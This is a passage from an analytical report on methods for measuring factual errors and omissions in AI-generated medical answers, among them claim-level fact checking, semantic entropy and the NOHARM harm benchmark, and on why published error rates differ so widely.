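In *Baichuan-M3*, each claim must make sense by itself, so the program replaces "it" with the name of the drug, for example. It also removes repeated claims and fragments that state no fact. The program searches for evidence until it determines that it has enough for a verdict.

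### The weighted hallucination rate

The simplest score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, here 5 of 8, or 62.5%. The Baichuan team instead uses a weighted hallucination rate:

H = (1.0 × refuted claims + 0.5 × uncertain claims) ÷ all claims

A supported claim has a weight of 0. A refuted claim has a weight of 1 because the evidence contradicts it, and an uncertain claim has a weight of 0.5 because it may still be true. The reply above has a rate of (2 + 0.5) ÷ 8, or 31%.

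Baichuan-M3's refuted and uncertain rates from earlier give an H of 2.45% + 0.5 × 2.07%, or about 3.5%. The same formula gives 3.8% for GPT-5.2-High and 8.4% for the earlier Baichuan-M2. M3 has a lower H than GPT-5.2-High only if uncertain claims have a weight above about 0.11, so the ranking of the two depends on the choice of weight.

The weights reflect the state of the evidence, not the danger to the patient, so a tenfold overdose counts the same as a wrong drug approval date. Adding four true but trivial claims would lower this rate too, from 31% to 21%.

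### Claims that lose their conditions

Splitting a sentence can change its meaning. A program might split the third sentence badly, into "You take a water pill" and "Ibuprofen can damage your kidneys". No medical source can confirm the first claim, and the second omits the original condition.

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found many such faults in FActScore, a popular method developed on biographies. Their data included the statement that if certain tests are rare, a doctor may recommend a specialist. The claims FActScore extracted from it included "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist."

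The team compared MedScore, its own method for medical text, with two existing methods, FActScore and VeriScore. It tested them on 300 replies that doctors had posted on Reddit and a language model had expanded with explanations and sympathetic remarks. The table shows the average share of claims that each source of evidence supported.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | GPT-4o's own knowledge | OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | Doctor's original reply | Medical texts |
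|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 84% | 81% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 95% | 93% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 94% | 94% | 65% |

The same answers therefore score between 32% and 95%. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, accepted most of the badly formed claims that GPT-4o rejected. Scores against medical texts are low partly because the search often found no relevant passage, so the checker marked true claims as false. The researchers also removed Wikipedia from the collection because searches sometimes returned the plots of medical films and TV shows.

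VeriScore's high scores are also misleading, because the averages leave out the 15% of answers in which it found no claims. Two annotators judged 28 of MedScore's 39 claims well formed, compared with 14 of FActScore's 75 and 9 of VeriScore's 10, but they examined only three answers.

The number of claims extracted also depends on which model splits the answer. The Baichuan team reported that a small model extracted an average of 8.5 claims without special training and about 47 after it. Even the trained version found only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found.

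### Checking claims against a patient's records

Claims about one patient can be checked against that patient's records. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against the notes of 100 patients. For each claim, their software retrieved up to 50 relevant facts from the notes, and a language model labelled the claim supported, not supported or not addressed. In one AI-written summary, the system flagged a claim that a man had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, doctors had put it in for a procedure.

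To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus for 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences.

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favours the software, though, because they compared VeriFact with a consensus of clinicians, but compared clinicians with each other. A consensus removes individual slips, so a single clinician would also match it more often than they match a colleague. Most of the statements were supported, which makes agreement easier. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. That figure is bound to be low because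 it excludes every statement they all accepted, but it suggests that doctors often disagree about possible errors.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that weren't in the notes. Its agreement on atomic claims was 79.2%, even when the researchers merged the two negative labels. Splitting the text into claims caused problems here too. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out, and the program matched a test with the wrong condition, producing the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye.

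Zeba and colleagues built a checker that uses fixed rules about numbers, dates, negation and similarity of wording instead of a language model. It reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 claims from summaries of patient records. Such rules give the same result every time, but they probably work less well on claims that need medical interpretation.

### Outdated evidence, misleading truths and omissions

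Even when a reply is split into claims perfectly, three problems remain. First, the evidence may be out of date. If the search finds an old page that describes acetaminophen as harmless to blood pressure, the label on that claim changes to "supported" and H falls from 31% to 19%, although the reply is no better. Patient records can be outdated too, and VeriFact treats everything in them as true, including old mistakes that doctors corrected in later notes.

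True claims can also mislead when they appear together. For example, a reply might say "Ramipril lowers blood pressure. Ibuprofen relieves back pain. Many people take ibuprofen without a prescription." A checker would mark all three claims as supported, but most readers would conclude that they can take both drugs. The checker would miss that conclusion because no single claim states it.

Omissions leave no claim to check either. A reply containing only the first sentence in the table would have a hallucination rate of 0%, even though it doesn't mention ibuprofen. Huang and colleagues and Chung's team both acknowledge that their methods can't detect missing information.

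*Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* offers a partial remedy, EntQA, which measures how many of the patient's details and diagnostic terms an answer retains. Across seven models, higher scores generally went with more accurate answers. EntQA could reveal that a reply ignored the water pill the person mentioned, but it is less likely to reveal a missing warning. An answer can also repeat a detail without taking it into account.

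### Semantic entropy

Some methods estimate the model's uncertainty, so they need no reference text. The simplest uses the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, which are separate from any confidence it states in words. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, this method had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.87 for GPT-4o on medical licensing questions. This means that a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time.

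Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the model writes freely. A model may be sure of a fact but divide its probability among many ways of wording it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. They ask a model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. Another model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy is

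SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of the group of answers with meaning C. The full method calculates it from token probabilities. A "discrete" version simply uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works for models whose probabilities are hidden, and it performs about as well.

One of the paper's examples is the question of what sotorasib, a cancer drug, targets. The correct answer is a mutated form of the protein KRAS known as G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. Suppose ten answers fall into these groups:

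| Meaning | Answers | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.36 |
| KRAS, with no form named | 1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differed. The last answer forms its own group because "G12C" implies "KRAS" but not the reverse. A doctor might reasonably count it with the first group, which would lower the entropy to 0.61. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case in which the software separated answers that gave a year from answers that gave the full date.

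Tests of semantic entropy used questions about biology, trivia and other subjects, and models that are now old. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

For longer texts, the method first splits the text into claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. If the new answers disagree with one another or with the claim, the claim is probably a guess.

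#### Errors that come back every time

Semantic entropy catches arbitrary inventions because a model that is guessing a dose tends to give a different answer each time. It misses errors the model learned in training. If the training text mostly describes acetaminophen as having no effect on blood pressure, all ten answers may repeat this, and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar acknowledges in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that the method won't catch consistent mistakes. It is therefore likely to miss outdated guidance and other errors that many web pages share.

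High entropy doesn't always mean an error either. If someone asks which painkiller to try, ten answers may name several reasonable options. Answers may also vary because the question is unclear. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a method that rewords the question to help distinguish unclear phrasing from gaps in the model's knowledge.

#### A test on medical images

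*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o answered each one 15 times, and the researchers rejected questions whose entropy was above a threshold. They used logarithms to base 10, so their stricter threshold of 0.3 corresponds roughly to an even split between two meanings. The sotorasib example would score 0.39 and be rejected at that threshold.

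GPT-4o correctly answered 51.7% of all the questions and 76.3% of the 334 that passed the stricter threshold. The filter therefore discarded about 110 correct answers and kept about 79 wrong ones. In one case, the model misidentified a type of scan even though its answer had an entropy of zero.

Much of the improvement came from dropping the hardest kind of question. The filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal in the image, and GPT-4o answered 4 of those 11 correctly. Patients care most about the abnormality, and the filtered system was still not usable for identifying it.

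### Can detectors point to the wrong words?

Readers can do little with a warning that an answer contains an error somewhere. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can find the error within a text. They took 300 accurate statements based on medical research and had a language model insert one error into each. The errors were split equally among swapped medical terms, altered relationships, wrong mechanisms and invented facts.

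Some detectors examine whole sentences, which are more likely to contain the error by chance than a short phrase is. The researchers therefore compared each detector with a random choice among units of the same kind:

lift = share of errors found by the detector − share found by a random choice

| Detector | Unit | Found the error | Random choice | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each clause with the evidence | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% | 20 |
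| SelfCheckGPT, compares repeated answers | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% | 13 |
| FAVA, a model trained to mark errors | Marked words | 55.3% | about 18.8% | 37 |
| AdaTriple, checks pairs of linked terms | Linked terms | 39.3% | 36.0% | 3 |

The first three clearly beat chance, but AdaTriple, which Chen's team had built earlier, did not. It turns text into links such as "drug A – treats – disease B". In about 41% of the statements, it extracted no link that involved the error, so it could not point to the error. This weakens a common claim by developers that such systems are explainable because each verdict applies to a particular link.

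AdaTriple still ranked second of five detectors at deciding whether a whole answer contained a hallucination, with an average F1 of 0.609. Chen and colleagues conclude that detecting an error and locating it are separate abilities. However, none of the detectors was very good at detecting errors. A program that flags every answer would get an F1 of 0.67 on a test where half the answers are false.

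The scoring was lenient, since a detector's output needed to share only one substantial word with the error. The scoring also ignored numbers and words of fewer than four letters, so it couldn't score an error such as "15 mg".

The researchers also examined 40 false answers from MedHallu without inserted errors. Three language models marked the words they identified as wrong and largely agreed with one another, but a human expert who reviewed 18 of the markings accepted only one fully and one in part. Most of the answers reversed a study's conclusion, so the error wasn't in any particular phrase. A language model had generated these answers to be false for MedHallu, although Chen and colleagues call them natural hallucinations. The sample therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot's ordinary errors are confined to a few words.

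### Cost, speed and agreement with doctors

The methods differ greatly in cost, and the studies measured their performance in different ways.

| Method | Cost or speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check claims against records | About 2.4 minutes per label | 88.5% agreement with one another |
| VeriFact checks the same claims | No clinician time; one machine with four graphics processors | 88.8% agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
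| Semantic entropy for images, 15 answers | About $0.72 and 6 seconds per question | Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, with 47% of questions answered |
| Token probabilities | Little beyond the original answer | AUC of 0.87 on exam questions |

Comparing the answers accounts for $0.61 of the $0.72 cost per question, because 15 answers require 15 × 14, or 210, checks of whether one implies another. Wienholt and colleagues consider this affordable for a hospital. For a free chatbot, the total would be $720,000 per million questions.

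Some versions need less computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) matches the usual performance with 41% fewer sampled answers on average. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes probes, small programs that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal values and lose only about 10% of the precision. Probes require access to those values, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial chatbots.

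Of the four methods in the table, only the two that check claims against records have a direct measure of agreement with clinicians. The Baichuan team compared its claim extractor with GPT-5, not doctors. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. When three medical students judged answers about hospital notes for Liao and colleagues, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.287, even though they could see the correct answers. One, a first-year student, was much stricter than the others.

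A developer could save money by estimating uncertainty first and searching for evidence only on the uncertain claims. This would work well for invented doses, but it would skip the search whenever the model consistently repeats outdated advice, which is when a current source would help most.

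## What the measured error rates show and why they differ

Published error rates for AI health answers range from about 1% to more than 80%. Asgari and colleagues found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written consultation notes. Rao and colleagues tested 21 models for a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. Eickhoff (2026) reports in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* that these models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. Accuracy rose above 90% when the models also had examination findings and laboratory results.

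Error rates depended on the task as well as the information. The models were good at naming a final diagnosis but worse at listing everything that could explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). The same group of models can therefore have a failure rate below 10% or above 80%, depending on the task.

Studies differ in what they count, what they treat as an error, who judges, which questions they use, how old the models are, and how the researchers set them up. Each row of this table compares two rates from the same study.

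| What differs | Study | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | SourceCheckup | About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support | Nearly 50% of its answers were not fully supported |
| Questions | Allaf and Ozcan | 1.8% of replies had an error that could change treatment | 26.7% did when the question contained an invented element |
| Age of model | Topaz and colleagues | 35.3% of responses from 2026 models gave an invented reference | 55.4% from models of all ages |
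| Settings | Omar and colleagues | 44% failure on made-up medical terms, with a one-line reminder | 66% without it |
| Definition | Maida and colleagues | 8.5% of GPT-5.2's answers had the wrong content | 25.4% had unsuitably firm or weak wording |
| Judge | *MedScore* | OpenBioLLM did not support 16% of one set of claims | GPT-4o did not support 68% of them |

Two studies usually differ in several of these ways at once, so one could report an error rate of 2% and the other 50% even if the answers were equally good.

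### From wrong claims to wrong answers

People read whole answers, so they need to know how many answers contain an error. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a chatbot that gets 2% of its claims wrong and makes 30 claims per answer, this is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 1 − 0.545 ≈ 45%

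If a chatbot makes 30 claims per answer and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, its developer could truthfully report that 98% of its claims are right, and a critic could truthfully report that almost half of its answers contain an error. To get the share of faulty answers below 5%, the developer would have to cut the error rate per claim to about 0.17%.

Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question may get several claims wrong at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6's citation failures, for example, seem to have clustered. At a 2% error rate, 30-claim answers contain an average of 0.6 wrong claims, however the errors are spread. If each faulty answer contained three wrong claims, only 20% of answers would be faulty. The 45% figure, which assumes that errors are independent, is therefore probably too high for most real chatbots with that error rate.

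The same conversion makes the 1.47% rate of unsupported sentences look less reassuring. The 12,999 sentences that Asgari and colleagues evaluated came from about 450 notes, or roughly 29 per note. If the errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one unsupported sentence. But only 84 of the unsupported sentences were major errors, so at most 19% of the notes could have contained a major error.

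### The BMJ Open audit

In April 2026, many news stories reported that half of AI health answers are wrong. The figure comes from an audit in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues, summarised in HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). In February 2025, the team put 50 questions to the free versions of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) and got 250 answers.

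The researchers chose five subjects where misinformation is common (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and wrote ten questions on each. They modelled the questions on ones people ask, but also worded them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice.

Two experts in each subject graded the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The experts considered accuracy, completeness and false balance, which means presenting unscientific claims as if they had as much support as scientific ones.

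CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives the overall percentages and some of the counts for open questions. The other figures in the table follow from these and from Eickhoff's percentages.

| Grade | All answers | Open questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-problematic | 126 (50.4%) | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 75 (30.0%) | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
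| Highly problematic | 49 (19.6%) | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

Closed questions often had one correct answer, while open questions usually asked for a list. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something bad, which may explain part of the gap. Eickhoff's example of an open question people ask, "Which supplements are best for overall health?", could also lead a chatbot to recommend supplements to someone who may not need any.

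The share of problematic answers varied even more between subjects than between the two types of question. Roughly a quarter of answers about vaccines and cancer were problematic. The other three subjects must have averaged about two thirds for the overall rate to reach 49.6%. The researchers could have reported either figure as the overall rate if they had chosen fewer subjects.

The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. Grok gave the largest number of problematic answers, 29 of 50. BMJ Group describes all 29 as highly problematic, but Eickhoff's figures suggest that the 29 include both problematic grades. The chatbots refused only two questions. In 25 attempts, none produced a fully accurate list of references.

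An answer rated somewhat problematic may contain no false statement but leave out something important, so this result does not mean that half of AI health answers are wrong. Tiller and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may have made problematic answers look more common than they are. Eickhoff argues that the test still reflects real use, because most people have the free versions and few word their questions carefully. That is partly fair, but careless wording differs from wording designed to draw out misinformation. On the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, clinicians corrected a false assumption in only about 3% of questions.

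The audit is evidence that these chatbots handled leading questions badly in early 2025, but it appeared 14 months after the team collected the answers, and companies had replaced most of the models by then.

### NOHARM and the potential for harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, counted cases instead of claims and asked whether following the advice could hurt the patient. Their NOHARM test uses electronic consultations, in which a doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. The latest version, from 2026, covers more systems and adds a trial with doctors.

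#### Building the test

The researchers started with 4,356 consultations at Stanford Health Care and selected 100, ten in each of ten specialties. They changed details that might identify the patients. For each case, specialists then picked ten alterations that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This produced another 1,000 versions.

Eight language models suggested good and bad ways to manage each case. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three doctors rated every action, which makes 12,747 ratings. They used this scale:

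| Rating | Meaning | Potential harm if the answer gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The answer should recommend this | Severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm from leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The answer should not recommend this | Mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm from including it |

An action counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe; otherwise it dropped one level. AI graders then matched each answer to the list of actions, and they agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another.

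In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy drug, and wanted to have her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The graders found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a cautious second attempt as reasonable and recommended a slower infusion after preventive medicines. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

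#### What the models left out

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical search tools, which base their answers on sources such as medical articles and guidelines. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates, but the differences among the four were too small to be sure of.

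The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Doing nothing is a relevant comparison because a patient who can't reach a specialist may get no advice at all.

A single omission could count as severe only in the 37% of cases that had a critical step. If about 80% of the worst system's severe failures were omissions, it left out a critical step in roughly half of those cases. The best system did so in at most 8% of them.

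All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference, though the clinical tools' performance fell less. A test that uses only one version of each case can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

The good results for clinical search tools conflict with the *Nature Medicine* study that OpenEvidence disputes. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* reports that general models beat the clinical tools on every test in that study. The tests included 500 exam questions, which don't measure whether a plan is complete.

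Test settings may also affect scores. In NOHARM, a prompt asking for complete advice raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, although the clinical tools still scored higher. Clinical products scored lower when people tested them by hand than when software sent the questions directly, though the two sets of tests took place at different times.

#### Potential harm is not observed harm

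NOHARM measured errors in advice that nobody followed, so its rates don't show how many patients AI has injured. Wu and colleagues caution against reading them as real-world event rates. In practice, a doctor might notice that the advice left out a test and order it anyway. The graders were also strict, and often counted a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor.

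The rates for ordinary patients could be lower, because these problems had puzzled doctors enough that they asked for help, and most questions from the public are probably easier. But the rates could also be higher, because doctors wrote the original questions and the researchers filled in missing details. Patients often leave such details out and are less likely to notice a gap in the reply.

#### The trial with 101 physicians

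The researchers then tested whether AI helps doctors with these cases. They recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine, and each wrote management plans for six cases. The physicians could use the internet and reference works but no AI for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and use any resource, including AI, for the last two.

Each plan received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case has three necessary steps, one at each level. A plan that includes the mild and moderate steps but misses the severe one has a recall of 9 ÷ 33, or 27%, while a plan with only the severe step has a recall of 73%.

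Physicians scored modestly higher when they could use AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Some never opened the chatbot. Those who did sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the originals and GPT-5.4's own, evidently because the doctors and the model missed different things.

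This is encouraging evidence for AI as a second opinion, but a written test favours thoroughness. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a physician writing as allenlimd, makes this objection to a 2026 *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues. One of the study's rubrics had 22 items and no penalty for unnecessary tests, so an AI could earn most of the points by listing everything. The objection has less force against NOHARM, which penalises harmful recommendations and where adjusting for length barely changed the models' ranking. But a busy doctor may lose points there for leaving out a step that seemed too obvious to write down.

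### OpenAI's figures from live traffic

Test questions can't show how often a chatbot makes mistakes in everyday use. OpenAI has better data for that, because it can run automated monitors on real conversations. In June 2026 it reported that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, during which OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users.

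OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so we can't work out how common errors are now or compare ChatGPT with another chatbot. If the monitors had originally flagged 10% of answers, the rate would now be 2.9%, or 29 million of every billion health answers. If they had originally flagged 1%, it would be 0.29%, or 2.9 million per billion.

The starting rate alone wouldn't be enough to interpret the result, because OpenAI also hasn't reported how many errors the monitors miss or how many correct answers they flag. A monitor for factual problems could also miss omissions, which make up most of the errors in NOHARM.

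Even a real fall of 71% could come from shorter answers rather than better accuracy per claim. If 2% of claims were wrong, cutting answers from 30 claims to 7 would lower the share of answers with an error from 45% to 13%. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and a better model is the more likely explanation. Publishing the average number of claims per answer would help to rule out shorter answers as the cause.

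OpenAI also compared its models with physicians, who wrote answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then assessed both sets of answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clear communication. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, they rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and older models. Its answers also missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals.

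This comparison uses realistic conversations and expert judges, so it is good evidence that a free chatbot can write better answers than many doctors do. It doesn't give an error rate, though, and an answer that scores higher overall can still contain a dangerous mistake. OpenAI also trains its models with physicians' feedback on qualities similar to those being scored, whereas the doctors who wrote answers may never have seen the criteria. Reviewers who recognise ChatGPT's style may also judge its answers differently, and OpenAI doesn't report whether it tried to prevent this.

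### Why strong diagnosis and frequent omissions can both be true

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced even stronger results, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model simulate a panel of medical experts and diagnose a patient step by step, which is harder than answering an exam question. The system first chooses what to ask about the patient's history and physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and revises its list of possible diagnoses, as The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains.

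Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 unusually difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO got 81% of the difficult cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

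The physicians worked alone, while a real patient with a baffling illness would probably see several specialists. The study also didn't assess treatment or what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients talk to MAI-DxO and doctors assess the same patients independently.

These results don't contradict NOHARM, because a diagnosis is one answer and a management plan has many parts. Suppose a plan needs eight steps and a model includes each one 95% of the time. If the omissions are independent, the chance that the plan is complete is

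0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

so a third of the plans would leave something out. The model could have named the right disease in every case.

The two tests also evaluate different systems under different conditions. MAI-DxO can keep asking for information until it gives a diagnosis. In NOHARM, a system gets one written case and one chance to answer, and nothing prompts it to add a test it left out or a warning about when the patient should return. An ordinary chatbot falls between the two because it can ask questions but often doesn't.

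The amount of information available also affects how far AI outperforms doctors. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the AI scored 67% at emergency triage, compared with 50% to 55% for two experienced physicians, according to allenlimd. By the time the patients were admitted and full test results were available, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Rao and colleagues found that models did badly when they had little information, but doctors find such cases hard too, so a model can have a high error rate and still give better advice than a doctor.

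In Bean and colleagues' trial, a single model was better at diagnosis than at advice. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o nearly always named a relevant condition but recommended the right course of action only about two thirds of the time. A reply to the student whose severe headache began at the cinema could correctly mention a bleed around the brain but not tell them to call an ambulance.
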